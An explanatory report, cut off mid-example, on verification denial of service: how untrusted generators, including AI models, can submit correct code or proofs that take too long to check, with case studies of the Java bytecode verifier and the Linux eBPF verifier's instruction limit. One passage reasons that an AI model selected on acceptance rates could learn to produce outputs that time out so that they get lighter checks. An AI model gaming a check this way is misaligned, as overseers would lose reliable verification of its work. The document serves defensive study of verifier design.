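# When untrusted generators produce code or proofs that are too expensive to verify

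## What it means for checking to be too expensive

Formal verification uses one program, the verifier, to establish that another program or a mathematical proof has a stated property. For instance, a verifier might establish that code never reads outside its own memory, or that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines. Verification matters most when nobody has reason to trust the code's source, as when a browser runs a downloaded program, an operating system loads a stranger's extension, or a company merges code that an AI model wrote. That source, whether a person, a program or an AI model, is the generator. "Untrusted" means that the generator's claims about its own output don't count as evidence.

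A check can run out of time, memory or money even when the generator's code or proof is correct. This differs from the more familiar failure, in which a verifier accepts something false.

### Obligations and results

A verifier accepts an output only after establishing one or more statements about it, its verification obligations. For a line of code that reads element *i* of an array, the obligation might be that *i* is at least zero and less than the array's length whenever execution reaches that line. Each check ends in one of three results:

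- **verified**: the verifier has established the statement;
- **refuted**: it has found a counterexample, such as an input that makes *i* too large;
- **unknown**: it has stopped without doing either, because it hit a time or memory limit or had nothing left to try.

A result of *unknown* means only that the check failed to reach an answer. In a benchmark from *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a SAT solver is used to determine whether two circuits, commonly multipliers for 16-bit numbers, ever produce different outputs. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Here, the formula describes both circuits and requires their outputs to differ. If the solver finds satisfying values, they give an input on which the circuits differ. If it shows that no such values exist, the circuits agree. Otherwise, the result is unknown. The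 baseline solver settled none of the four problems in the validation set.

Verification only shows that a theorem holds as stated, so a checker can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, supplies an AI-generated version of the paper's main theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Liew still had to read the definitions by eye, and warns that they remain a potential source of error.

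### Soundness and availability

*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, uses a simplified model in which a verifier *V* takes a program *P* and an assertion *a* and answers either "true" or "don't know". The verifier is sound if it never accepts a false assertion, meaning that *V(P, a)* = true implies that *P* has the property *a*. It is precise if it also answers "true" for every true assertion. The paper notes that a verifier which answers "don't know" to everything is sound. Such a verifier is useless, but it meets the definition because soundness does not guarantee a definite answer, let alone a quick one.

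So an obligation that takes too much computation to check harms the verifier's availability, its capacity to return results when people need them, but not its soundness. Security researchers have long made this distinction for ordinary servers. *Inputs of Coma*, by Chang, Jiang and colleagues, studied single requests that tie up a server without breaking any rule of the language it runs in. In one example, a short search pattern could keep the processor of a file server, wu-ftpd, at full load for up to ten minutes. The matching routine was correct, but its programmers had not realised how many recursive calls such a pattern could trigger.

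Verification denial of service occurs when someone or something uses up a verifier's time, memory or money in this way, so that other work waits or goes unchecked. It does harm in three ways.

Expensive checks delay honest work. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) reports an experiment on Bro, a program that inspects network traffic for signs of an attack. Bro kept its records in a hash table, a lookup structure that is fast only when its entries are spread over many slots. When Crosby and Wallach sent packets whose entries all fell into one slot, Bro slowed from about 1,200 packets a second to 24, and all other packets had to wait.

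A service with a fixed daily allowance of machine time can use all of it on a handful of obligations. Any that arrive later that day go unchecked, however little time their checks would have taken.

An output can also get through with no check, or a lighter one, because the full check takes too many resources. In the Bro experiment, the backlog filled the queue and the operating system began to discard packets that Bro had not yet read. Bro lost 71% of its input, even though the traffic was well below the capacity of a dial-up modem. Crosby and Wallach point out that an attacker could use this to hide a second attack.

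That last harm can occur without an attacker. In a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and each is supposed to re-run the transactions in everyone else's blocks. In 2020, Ethereum paid miners for new blocks but not for checking, which gave them a reason to skip the checks. This temptation is called the verifier's dilemma, and *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much a miner gains by giving in to it. In one modeled case, ten equal miners together produce a block every 12 seconds, each block takes 3.18 seconds to check, and every block is valid. If a single miner skips the checks, its share of the rewards rises from 10% to about 12%, or to about 11% if the other miners each spread the checking over four processors. The effect was small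 at the block sizes of the time, but it grows as blocks take longer to check.

Something like this happened in July 2015, when roughly half of Bitcoin's mining power was building on blocks that it had not fully validated. A small miner that had not upgraded its software produced an invalid block, and other miners extended it. The ledger split for about an hour and a half, and some users' wallets showed confirmations that were not real. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) attributes the split to the verifier's dilemma. The miners who extended the bad block had not run a verifier on it, so the fault was not an unsound verifier, and a more careful one would not have prevented the split.

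### The cost ratio

How bad the problem gets depends on an item's cost ratio. This is the amount of resources the verifier uses to check the item divided by the amount the generator uses to produce it, both measured in the same unit.

If a programmer spends eight hours writing a function that takes ten minutes to verify, the ratio of verification time to writing time is 1/48. If an AI model writes the same function in ten seconds, verification still takes ten minutes, so the ratio rises to 60. When people did the writing, their effort limited how much they could submit, and automation removes that limit. At a ratio of 60, a generator running continuously on one machine keeps 60 verifier machines busy. At a ratio of 1,000, less than a minute and a half of generation produces enough work to occupy a verifier for 24 hours.

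A single ratio of the victim's work to the attacker's can understate the problem. Crosby and Wallach spent about an hour of processor time finding strings that collide in the hash tables of Perl, a programming language. Perl took nearly two hours to load some 90,000 of those strings, against less than two seconds for strings that did not collide in that version. The ratio was a little under 2 for the first batch, but it is enormous for the second, because the attacker can send the same strings again and only has to transmit them. Perl's work also grows with the square of the number of strings, so doubling the strings quadruples the work. What matters for a service is therefore how much work the generator needs to produce the *next* slow item once it has a method.

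The ratio can also be very low for difficult work. Someone who searches for a month and produces a complete proof that can be checked in a second has done nearly all of the work. Certificates are designed to make this possible. They are extra data that let a simple checker confirm a claim without searching.

### Why no verifier is fast on everything

Some of the difficulty of checking general programs is provably unavoidable. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any nontrivial question about what the program computes. Cousot and colleagues prove a version for verifiers. Where assertions concern only a program's input-output behaviour, a verifier that is both sound and precise exists only if each assertion holds of all programs or of none. Their verifiers must always halt, so for any other assertion, a sound verifier must return "don't know" for some program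 that does have the property. A real verifier might instead run forever, and a timeout turns that run into an unknown. Better engineering can change which programs get no definite answer, but there will always be some.

This theorem doesn't apply to many practical obligations, because they are finite. If a function takes two 32-bit numbers and always stops, a verifier could in principle try every input. The difficulty is that ruling out flaws takes more work than showing that one exists. Anyone can confirm a flaw by running the program on a single input that makes it fail, but the absence of flaws is a claim about all inputs.

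In complexity theory, NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check quickly, such as "does some input break this circuit?" The opposite question, "is every input safe?", belongs to coNP. Nobody knows whether every true claim of this second kind has a short proof, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's size. Most researchers expect not. If they are right, then in every proof format, some true claims have only very long proofs, so asking the generator to supply the proof cannot make all checking fast.

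Some proof formats are known to require extremely long proofs of simple facts. Most modern SAT solvers implicitly build proofs in a system called resolution, whose only rule is to conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". They therefore cannot finish faster than the length of the shortest resolution proof allows. In 1985, Armin Haken showed that resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. The principle is easy to understand, but these solvers fail on it even at modest values of n.

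### One claim, several prices

The time a check takes can depend heavily on the verifier's method. For example, a verifier might have to prove that x\*y == y\*x for all 32-bit x and y. There are 2^64 pairs of values, so testing every pair at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A verifier with the algebraic rule that multiplication is commutative can apply it and answer at once.

The shortcut applies only when the `*` in the program already means multiplication. If the verifier must instead prove that a new circuit multiplies correctly, it cannot assume that the circuit obeys the rule, because that is part of what it has to prove.

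Solvers commonly handle fixed-width numbers with bit-blasting, a method between enumeration and algebra. They turn each bit into a true-or-false variable and each multiplication into a circuit, then pass the resulting formula to a SAT solver. This works well for addition and comparison but badly for multiplication. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017) cites a 2016 report by Armin Biere, who develops SAT solvers, that no known technique could handle the bit-level formula for commutativity of multiplication beyond 16 bits. By comparison, enumerating all pairs of 16-bit numbers takes about four seconds at a billion pairs a second.

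Biere conjectured that resolution proofs of such facts must grow exponentially with the number of bits. Beame and Liew showed that this is wrong for commutativity, which has polynomial-size proofs for several standard multiplier circuits. This helped little in practice. Liew puts the size of the best known commutativity proofs for n-bit numbers at the order of n^6 log n, and at 32 bits n^6 alone is over a billion. Experiments also indicated that solvers do not find these proofs, even with substantial guidance.

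Associativity, (xy)z = x(yz), is harder. Liew shows that, for the usual multiplier circuits, every resolution proof of it has size at least 2 to a power that grows like (n / log n)^(1/4). This bound grows faster than any polynomial, so better search heuristics cannot make this kind of solver scale to wider numbers. The theorem's constants are too weak to give a useful figure for 64 bits.

Solver developers have mostly dealt with this by keeping such questions away from the SAT solver. Bitwuzla, cvc5 and Z3, three widely used solvers, first rewrite products into a standard order, which handles commutativity and associativity before bit-blasting. If the rewriting does not settle the question, they fall back on bit-blasting. Two submissions that mean the same thing can therefore take very different amounts of computation to check if the rewriting works on only one of them.

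Beame and Liew describe algebraic techniques that verified 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes, but on the non-algebraic parts of a circuit, the same techniques can handle only problems several orders of magnitude smaller than SAT solvers can. The computation needed to check a claim always depends on both the claim and the method, so a generator with information about which method a service runs can partly predict which claims will take a lot of computation to check there.

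### Malice, optimisation pressure and accident

A verifier can receive obligations that take a lot of computation to check for different reasons. In the simplest case, an attacker deliberately finds and sends such an input. The colliding strings and packets above show that this is feasible, although Crosby and Wallach tested them on their own machines and did not report a real-world attack.

Optimisation pressure can produce slow inputs with less expertise. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that starts from ordinary inputs, changes them at random, counts how many instructions the target program executes on each, and keeps the slowest for further changes. In an example with a simple sorting routine, changing one number in a five-number list raises the count from 37 executed lines to 52, and further rounds lead to the routine's worst case, a fully sorted list,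 even though the tool has no model of what sorting is. On bzip2, a compression program, it found inputs that made decompression 300 times slower.

SlowFuzz rewards slowness directly, but a generator could come under similar pressure without anyone intending it. If a service gives only a light check to outputs whose verification times out, and someone trains or selects an AI model on how often the service accepts its outputs, then selection favours outputs that time out over outputs that the verifier refutes. This is an inference from how selection works, and the SlowFuzz experiments did not test it.

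The remaining cases are accidental, and ordinary code can cause them. Cryptographic programs have to multiply wide integers, and Liew lists verifying such programs among the applications that suffer because SAT solvers handle multiplication poorly. The same function could come from an honest cryptographer or a saboteur.

In that case the verifier can't determine intent from the file. Sometimes the form of an input does reveal it. Chang and colleagues found a pattern of nested braces and asterisks that stalled wu-ftpd, and they saw no legitimate reason for a remote user to send it. But the developers had already patched the server against an earlier pattern, a plain run of asterisks, and the patch didn't stop the new one. Chang and colleagues call the point at which an expensive computation becomes an attack "a judgment call", because there is a large grey area between the obviously benign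 and the obviously malicious. A hard cap, a fixed limit on the resources spent on one obligation, avoids that judgment, but it stops the cryptographer's function at the same point as the saboteur's.

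## The Java bytecode verifier: small valid programs that took minutes to hours to check

In 2003, Java's built-in verifier had no hard cap on its running time. Java compilers produce class files containing bytecode, a list of simple instructions for a program called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). Browsers of the time downloaded small Java programs, called applets, and ran them as soon as a page opened. Oracle's *The class File Format*, a chapter of the JVM specification, explains that a browser receives class files already compiled and can't assume that a trustworthy compiler produced them. The JVM therefore verifies every class file before running it.

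Bytecode keeps its working values on a stack and in numbered local variables. Gal, Probst and Franz (2003), in *A denial of service attack on the Java bytecode verifier*, list what the verifier has to establish for each method, which is Java's name for a function:

- every instruction receives values of the right type;
- the code never takes a value from an empty stack or overfills the stack;
- execution stays inside the method;
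- the code initialises variables and objects before using them.

Types matter most for security. The JVM uses a reference to locate an object in memory, so a program that could use an integer of its choice as a reference could reach memory it should not access. The JVM could check for this at every instruction as the program runs, but that would slow every run, so the verifier checks once in advance.

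### Passes over the code until nothing changes

The verifier executes a method on types instead of values. For example, it treats 2 + 3 as an integer plus an integer, and records the result as an integer instead of 5.

Two paths through the code can reach the same instruction with different types in the same variable. If variable 3 holds an object of class B on one path and of class C on the other, and both classes extend class A, the verifier records the variable as an A. If one path leaves an integer in the variable and the other a reference, the verifier marks the variable as unusable and rejects any method that later reads it. In both cases it must recheck the instructions that follow, because it may have checked them against the wrong type.

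Sun Microsystems, which developed Java, used a simple loop for this, and most other JVM makers adopted Sun's code:

1. Mark the first instruction of the method.
2. Go through all the instructions from top to bottom, skipping those without a mark.
3. At a marked instruction, clear the mark, check that the current types suit the instruction, and work out the types after it.
4. Pass those types on to every instruction that could run next. If this changes what the verifier had recorded there, mark that instruction.
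5. If the pass came across any marked instruction, start another pass.

The loop always ends because each merge makes a type more general, which can happen only a limited number of times. Ordinary programs need only a few passes.

### Four blocks, four passes

The order in step 2 creates the weakness. When an instruction passes new types to one further down, the verifier gets to it in the same pass. When it passes them to one further up, the verifier has already gone by, and the news has to wait for the next pass. This program, adapted from Probst, Gal and Franz, in *Average Case vs. Worst Case*, makes all the information travel upwards:

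```
Start:  store an integer in variable 1, then jump to L0
L3:     return
L2:     if 0 = 0 jump to L3, otherwise jump to L2
L1:     if 0 = 0 jump to L2, otherwise jump to L1
L0:     if 0 = 0 jump to L1, otherwise jump to L0
```

When the program runs, it jumps to L0, L1, L2 and L3 in turn and stops. The verifier does not evaluate conditions, so it allows for both outcomes of each "if". In the first pass, it checks the start and marks L0. It then moves down past L3, L2 and L1, which have no marks yet, and checks L0. Checking L0 marks L1, but L1 is above L0, so it has to wait for the next pass.

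| Block, in file order | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | checked | | | |
| L3 | | | | checked |
| L2 | | | checked | |
| L1 | | checked | | |
| L0 | checked | | | |

On a fifth pass, the verifier finds no marks and accepts the method. If the same four blocks were in the order L0, L1, L2, L3, the verifier would check them all on the first pass.

With N blocks in the bad order, the verifier needs at least N passes. Each pass visits every instruction, even if only to check whether it is marked, so the work grows with N². The version that Gal and colleagues tested also stores an empty reference in the variable in every block. This conflicts with the integer, and the verifier has to propagate the conflict through the blocks in the same way. They fitted 7,280 of these five-instruction blocks into the largest method that Java allows, which comes to about 265 million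 instruction visits.

### What the checks took

Gal and colleagues timed verification alone, without running the code, on version 1.4.1 of Sun's HotSpot JVM and a desktop PC with a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Checking time grew with the square of the method's length, and more steeply in a variant whose blocks each call a subroutine. The longest check of a single method took about 40 seconds. JVMs from other vendors were a little faster or slower, but Gal and colleagues knew of none that avoided the quadratic growth.

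The 40 seconds is the maximum for one method only because Java limits each method to 65,536 bytes of code, a limit the paper calls "probably accidental". An attacker can get around it by sending more methods, and 20 of them took about 15 minutes to check. The limit still helps, because the checking times for separate methods only add up. If Java had allowed all that code in one method, quadratic growth would have multiplied the 40 seconds by 400, to nearly four and a half hours.

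The size of a download doesn't reveal the attack either. Java programs usually travel in a compressed archive called a JAR. A bytecode jump specifies its target as a relative distance, so every block in the simpler program consists of the same nine bytes, and the repeated blocks compress to almost nothing. Probst and colleagues report that checking time rose more than 5,000-fold while the archive grew by less than 200 bytes. Once attackers have the pattern, they can produce another slow method without a new search and send it using very little bandwidth.

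The group also put a demonstration applet on a website. Gal and colleagues describe an archive of less than 3 kB, while a later paper by Probst and colleagues gives the applet's size as 10 kB without explaining the difference. Loading it took minutes to hours, depending on the machine and the JVM. Many browsers gave the user no way to interrupt the verifier, and some versions of Internet Explorer silently kept verifying after the user had left the page. A server has no user present to notice the problem and restart the JVM.

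Researchers produced these slowdowns on their own initiative, as demonstrations. Probst and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2005 workshop, knew of no reported attack of this kind in the wild. In 2008, Eric Bodden posted a second report, *A denial-of-service attack on the Java bytecode verifier*, and an online demonstration against the same generation of verifiers. The test programs were valid and did nothing harmful when run, and a JVM given enough time would have correctly accepted them.

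### Why the simple repairs fell short

Visiting the instructions in a better order, or keeping a list of marked instructions and going straight to them, could fix the bad layout, but Gal and colleagues reply that every such scheme has some quadratic case of its own. For example, suppose that variables 1 to 100 all hold objects of class B. A loop copies variable 99 into variable 100, then 98 into 99, and so on down to variable 1, and then puts an object of class C into variable 1. Each trip round the loop moves the new type one variable further along. The verifier has to follow it for about 100 trips through about 100 copies, and visiting the instructions in a different order doesn't reduce the number of trips.

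Lowering the limit on method length would have broken legitimate software, since parser generators and some other tools write very long methods. A filter for the attack's chain of blocks would miss programs with a less regular pattern. Probst and colleagues add that such a filter would bring back the pattern matching of virus scanners, which verification was supposed to make unnecessary. They did think that a limit on the total amount of code was probably acceptable for applets, and this would contain the version of the attack that sends many methods.

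The remaining option is to limit the check itself, by number of passes or by time. The paper raises two objections to this. The JVMs of the time treated verification as a single uninterruptible step, so adding a way to abort it required invasive changes. Any limit would also be arbitrary, so it might reject a useful program because its check ran long.

The second objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how many useful programs need long checks, which neither paper counts. The verifier reportedly finishes checking average programs in a few passes, while the attack needs thousands. A limit of several hundred passes would probably have stopped the attack and rejected very few other programs. A pass limit also gives the same result on fast and slow machines, and the Linux eBPF verifier relies on a similar limit on work.

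### Designing for the worst case

Probst and colleagues wanted to remove the slow cases instead of cutting them off, so they called for systems in which every component has a provable bound on its worst-case behaviour. They argue that engineers tune verifiers, compilers and lookup tables for typical inputs and hope that the worst case will be rare. This works when inputs come from ordinary use, but an attacker who chooses the input can send the worst case every time.

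A program can also stall a JVM after verification. The JVM usually then compiles the bytecode for the processor, and the compiler must choose which values to keep in the processor's few registers. The classic method treats this as a graph-colouring problem, and an attacker could send a program that makes the problem especially hard. An alternative, linear scan, always finishes in linear time but produces somewhat slower code. Probst and colleagues would make the same trade-off at every stage from a program's arrival to its execution.

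They built a verifier on the same principle. It first rewrites the bytecode into static single assignment form, in which each variable is assigned a value in only one place, then checks types. Every phase except the rewriting takes linear time. The verifier is slower than Sun's loop on average programs, so honest users would wait a little longer on every program in exchange for protection from the rare one that takes minutes or hours to check. Some advanced JVMs need the rewritten form for compilation anyway, so the added time is small for them.

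The principle has a practical limit, which the authors acknowledge when they recommend designing for the worst case "if it is known". Compilers use rules of thumb for several NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast on all inputs. A designer can limit the time spent on such a problem only by accepting a worse answer. In register allocation that means slower code, but in a verifier it means rejecting a valid program, which is what the authors disliked about time limits.

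*Proofing*, a companion report by the same three authors, avoids this problem for bytecode by changing the verifier's task. Its linear-time algorithm ensures that nothing unsafe reaches the JVM, without deciding whether a program is valid. Programs that would have passed the old verifier keep the same behaviour. The algorithm either rejects any other program or rewrites it into a safe one with unspecified behaviour.

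Gal and colleagues sketch how such rewriting could work. They give each type its own set of local variables, so an instruction that reads integer variable 1 can't return what the program stored in reference variable 1. This keeps integers and references apart without type analysis. Valid programs still run, but such a JVM would also run some programs that every other JVM rejects, which Gal and colleagues admit people may not find acceptable.

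A more drastic option was to replace bytecode. *A practical mobile-code format with linear verification effort* (Wang and Franz, 2003) presents a format that records, for each block of code, which other blocks every path must go through before reaching it. The verifier uses this record to determine where each variable is valid without following the jumps, so it checks each instruction once. Wang and Franz could translate existing bytecode into the new format, but everyone who received the translated code would have needed a new virtual machine.

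### Stack maps

The old verifier used a loop to work out what types each variable and stack entry could have at each point where paths meet. Java's designers kept bytecode but had the compiler write these types into the class file as a stack map, so the verifier only has to confirm them. A stack map is a simple form of certificate, and SAT solvers produce much more elaborate ones.

A stack map has one entry, called a frame, for the start of each block. The verifier goes through the method once, from top to bottom. At a jump, it compares the current types with the frame at the jump's target. At the start of a block, it makes the same comparison if the code above can run into the block, then continues with the types in the frame.

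In the four-block program, all four frames list variable 1 as an integer. The verifier reaches L3 first and assumes its frame is correct for now. At L2, it confirms that variable 1 holds an integer at the jump to L3. It checks the remaining frames in the same way at L1 and L0, so one pass is enough.

This is sound even if the compiler is untrusted, because a wrong stack map can at worst cause the verifier to reject the program it belongs to. If the frame at L1 wrongly declared a reference, the jump from L0 would arrive with an integer and the verifier would reject the method. If a frame declared too little, for instance by marking variable 1 as unusable, the jumps would pass, but any later instruction that reads the variable would fail verification.

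This check can take slightly more than linear time, although people usually describe it as linear. Under Oracle's rules, each comparison covers all of a method's local variables, and a method can have 65,535 of them. The limit on code size leaves room for about 16,000 short conditional jumps. A JVM that followed the rules literally would compare individual variables about a billion times for such a method. Stack maps eliminate the repeated passes, and the fixed size limits bound the remaining work.

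Java already had a version of this design when Gal and colleagues wrote. The K Virtual Machine, a small JVM for portable devices, used stack maps because full verification took too much time and memory on such devices. *JSR 202*, Sun's formal request to the Java Community Process to bring the technique to ordinary Java, calls the old algorithm resource-intensive and hard to specify, and promises simpler verification and faster loading. It does not mention denial of service. Its expert group began to form in December 2002, almost a year before the attack paper, so the redesign was not a response to the attack, though it did prevent the attack in new class files.

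Sun planned the change for Java 1.5 but delivered it with Java SE 6 in December 2006. It became compulsory in stages, and the version number inside each class file decides which rules apply:

| Class file version | How the JVM verifies it | If the stack map check fails |
|---|---|---|
| below 50.0 | old method, working out the types | the file has no stack maps |
| 50.0 (Java SE 6) | stack maps | the JVM may try the old method |
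| 51.0 and above (Java SE 7 onwards) | stack maps | the JVM rejects the file |

The fallback for version 50.0 was meant for the many legitimate tools that edit bytecode after compilation. A tool that changed the code without updating the frames would produce valid methods with wrong stack maps. The specification lets a JVM accept such files through the old verifier, and the lost time is expected to push toolmakers into fixing their output. A JVM that ever falls back for version 50.0 must do so whenever the stack map check fails.

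*Maintenance Review of JSR 924* (Buckley, 2011) lists the changes for Java SE 7, which ended the fallback for newer files and banned the subroutine instructions that had made the steeper attack possible. According to a bug report at OpenJDK, the project that develops the standard open-source JVM, early builds of Java SE 7 still fell back for files above version 50.0, contrary to the specification. The developers corrected this before release.

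### The old verifier is still there

Sun had promised that new JVMs would continue to run old class files, which have no stack maps. The Java SE 22 specification still requires every JVM, except those on smart cards and small devices, to support the old verification method for class files below version 50.0. OpenJDK has also kept the fallback for version 50.0. OpenJDK 13 deprecated only the option that controls the fallback, on the grounds that hardly anyone would want to switch it off.

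HotSpot's source code, as published by OpenJDK, shows that it chooses between the two verifiers by reading the class file's version number, which the generator writes. An attacker can therefore send a new file to the old verifier by labeling it 49.0, or by labeling it 50.0 and leaving out the stack maps, which makes HotSpot fall back to the old verifier. The limit on method size still applies, and a modern processor would check the 2003 examples much faster than a Pentium 4, but the party with the most to gain from slow verification can still choose it. A service that accepts class files from strangers can prevent this by refusing anything below version 51.0, though it would also turn away libraries that nobody has recompiled since Java SE 6.

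## The Linux eBPF verifier: a fixed limit on checking work

The Java verifier of 2003 had no limit on its running time. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier can do far more work on a short program, so its developers keep it usable by setting a hard limit on that work.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the machine's memory and devices. eBPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for instance to filter network packets, record what other software is doing or choose which process runs next. The kernel translates each program into machine code and runs it at full speed, so a faulty program could corrupt the kernel's memory, leak secrets or freeze the machine, as eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains. As in Java, the verifier therefore checks every program before it runs. It must establish, among other things, that the program always ends and never reads memory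 that is off limits or uninitialised.

### Following every path

The verifier starts at the first instruction with a state, a record of what each register and stack slot could contain, and updates it at every instruction. It tracks ranges of numbers as well as types, and it checks each path separately, whereas Java's verifier merges the types that arrive from different paths. If register 3 holds a number between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier copies the state. It continues down one path with the range 21 to 30 and saves the other copy, with the range 10 to 20, for later. Tracking each path separately lets the verifier accept code that is safe only because of an earlier test, such as a read from a packet after the program has checked where the packet ends.

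The drawback is the number of paths. In the following program, `coin()` returns 0 or 1 at random, and the array is large enough for every possible index, so the program is safe:

```
total = 0
if coin() = 1 then total = total + 1
if coin() = 1 then total = total + 2
if coin() = 1 then total = total + 4
...
read array[total]
```

There are two possible totals after the first test, four after the second and eight after the third. Each of these lines takes about three instructions: get the coin, test it and add. With 19 such lines, the program is about 60 instructions long, but the total can have 524,288 different values by the last line. A verifier that follows each value separately processes at least 1.3 million instructions.

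To reduce this work, the verifier saves its state at some points in the program. When a later path reaches one of these points in a state that the saved one covers, the verifier drops the path, because it has already checked everything that could follow. Cilium's *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021), from an open-source networking project built on eBPF, calls this state pruning and says that loading would be unacceptably slow without it. If the last line of the example did not use the total, the differences between the paths would not matter. The verifier could follow one path to the end and drop the others almost at once, processing not many more than 60 instructions in all. The original example is nearly the same length but takes some 20,000 times as much checking.

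Loops also multiply the work. Before Linux 5.3, the verifier rejected every loop, so programmers had the compiler copy out the loop body once for each iteration. The verifier now accepts a loop that it can follow to the end. In an example from eBPF Docs, a loop of 20 instructions with a few branches, run up to 100 times, counts as a few thousand instructions. Inside two nested loops of 250 iterations each, the same 20 instructions count as at least 1.25 million.

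Function calls have a similar effect. The verifier rechecks an ordinary ("static") function at every call, with that call's arguments. Since Linux 5.6, programmers have been able to declare a function global instead. The verifier then checks it only once but assumes nothing about its arguments, so the function has to be safe for any it might receive.

### From 32,768 instructions to a million

The verifier counts every instruction it processes, including repeats, and refuses the program if the count passes a fixed limit. Kernel developers have raised that limit four times:

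| Linux version | Limit on instructions processed |
|---|---|
| 3.18 | 32,768 |
| 4.7 | 65,536 |
| 4.12 | 98,304 |
| 4.14 | 131,072 |
| 5.2 | 1,000,000 |

The last increase came from Alexei Starovoitov's patch *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, posted on 29 March 2019 after improvements to the verifier's speed. The faster verifier could process a million instructions in about a tenth of a second on a typical x86 machine, whatever the program contained, or in about a second on a kernel with extra debugging checks.

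With a half-second time limit, the ordinary kernel would accept a program that needed the full million instructions, but the debugging kernel would reject it. An instruction limit gives the same result on both kernels because it counts work, as a pass limit in Java does, rather than time. The result can still change between kernel versions, because a new version may prune differently.

A limit on the number of instructions checked limits verification time only if each instruction takes a similar amount of time to check, which was not the case before 2019. Starovoitov reports that specially crafted programs could take several seconds to verify, even though the limit was then 131,072 instructions. At the new speed, the verifier checks that many instructions in about 13 milliseconds, so a crafted program that took two seconds took about 150 times as long per counted instruction. Starovoitov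 doesn't say who wrote such programs, and he reports no attack.

Program length would have been a worse measure of checking work. Until Linux 5.2, the kernel also refused any program longer than 4,096 instructions. This confused users, because programs of a few hundred instructions could still hit the limit on work. The 2019 patch removed the length limit for administrators. According to Cilium, the kernel still applies it to users without the CAP_SYS_ADMIN permission or, since Linux 5.8, the narrower CAP_BPF.

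The 4,096-instruction limit only partly protects against unprivileged users. It restricts the length of their programs, but Starovoitov's patch lets the verifier process up to a million instructions for them, the same as for privileged users. A program like the 60-instruction example is well under the length limit and can still use up the whole million.

The cap also applies to each program separately. One eBPF program can pass control to another through a tail call, and the kernel verifies the two independently. In 2019, some users were already splitting a program into pieces and using all 32 permitted tail calls to do more work than the verifier would accept in a single program. Like Java's limit on method size, the cap restricts the size of each unit but not the number of units.

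### What the limit costs honest users

A program that reaches the limit may be perfectly safe, but the kernel treats an unknown result as refusal.

The limit encouraged programmers to make repeated attempts to find the largest program that would pass. Starovoitov describes applications that compile with some maximum, say 100, try to load the result, and reduce the maximum each time the kernel rejects it. The kernel has to check the program again on each attempt, and when a program exceeds the limit, the kernel does all the checking the limit allows before rejecting it.

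The results could also be hard to understand. Sometimes a program passed after its author added instructions or debugging output, and failed after the author removed code. Starovoitov doesn't explain why, but the cause is probably pruning, because extra instructions can change where the verifier saves its state and therefore which later paths it can drop.

Cilium's developers regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier. They can split a program with tail calls, reduce the number of branches or rearrange the code so that the verifier prunes more of it. One set of tests compiles their programs in the configurations most likely to approach the limit. Paul Chaignon, who wrote a guide to running these tests, says that changes to the verifier's pruning rules can have hard-to-predict effects. In his sample result, the verifier processed 748 instructions in 306 microseconds to check a small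 program.

Much larger programs are in use. Starovoitov and Zingerman, in *bpf: static stack liveness data flow analysis* (2026), published counts for four collections of programs before and after a change to the information that the verifier uses for pruning:

| Collection | Programs | Highest count before | Highest count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cilium | 134 | 207,593 | 152,012 |
| Process schedulers | 376 | 236,251 | 233,669 |
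| Meta | 1,540 | 434,763 | 666,036 |
| Kernel self-tests | 4,490 | 837,487 | 837,487 |

The self-tests include programs written to strain the verifier, so Meta's collection is a better guide to ordinary use. Its highest count after the change was two-thirds of the limit. The largest eBPF programs are therefore much closer to their limit than average Java programs would have been to a pass limit. A verifier update can also bring an unchanged program closer to the limit. The change reduced the count for most of Cilium's large programs, but raised it by 43% for one of them and by 74% for one of Meta's programs.

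Loops are a major reason why programs reach the limit. Eduard Zingerman, who wrote the 2026 change with Starovoitov, gave a talk on the problem at a conference in Tokyo in December 2025. The abstract, *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (Zingerman, 2025), identifies two weaknesses. First, the verifier's "widening" is too crude. Widening replaces a variable's exact value with a broader range, so that one round of a loop looks like the previous one and the verifier can stop. If the range is too broad, the verifier loses facts it needs to show that the code is safe. Second, the verifier doesn't work out bounds for induction variables, such as a counter that goes up by one each round.

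He proposes to fix this with data-flow analysis, which computes facts about each point in the program without following every path separately. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting of kernel developers, applies this to loops. SCEV, or "scalar evolution", is a compiler technique that expresses a variable as a formula in the number of rounds completed. For example, if a counter starts at zero and goes up by four each round, its value after *n* rounds is 4*n*. If the loop runs at most 100 times, the verifier can bound the counter without going through the rounds one by one.

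Programmers can already avoid the problem by rewriting their loops in special forms that the verifier handles better. Zingerman wants the verifier to accept ordinary C loops. This would replace much of the search that uses up the limit, but the limit would remain. In May 2026 he also proposed a smaller improvement, *bpf: better error reporting when verifier hits 1M instructions limit* (2026), which would report the chains of function calls that took the most work to verify.

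### An analysis that ran before the counter

Starovoitov and Zingerman's 2026 change improves pruning through liveness analysis. A stack slot is live at a given point in a program if the program might still read its current contents. When the verifier compares two states, it can ignore any slot that is not live.

A short example appears in an earlier patch series, *bpf: replace path-sensitive with path-insensitive live stack analysis* (2025):

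```
1: get a random number
2: store 42 in a stack slot
3: if the number is not 0, jump to 5
4: stop
5: read the stack slot
6: stop
```

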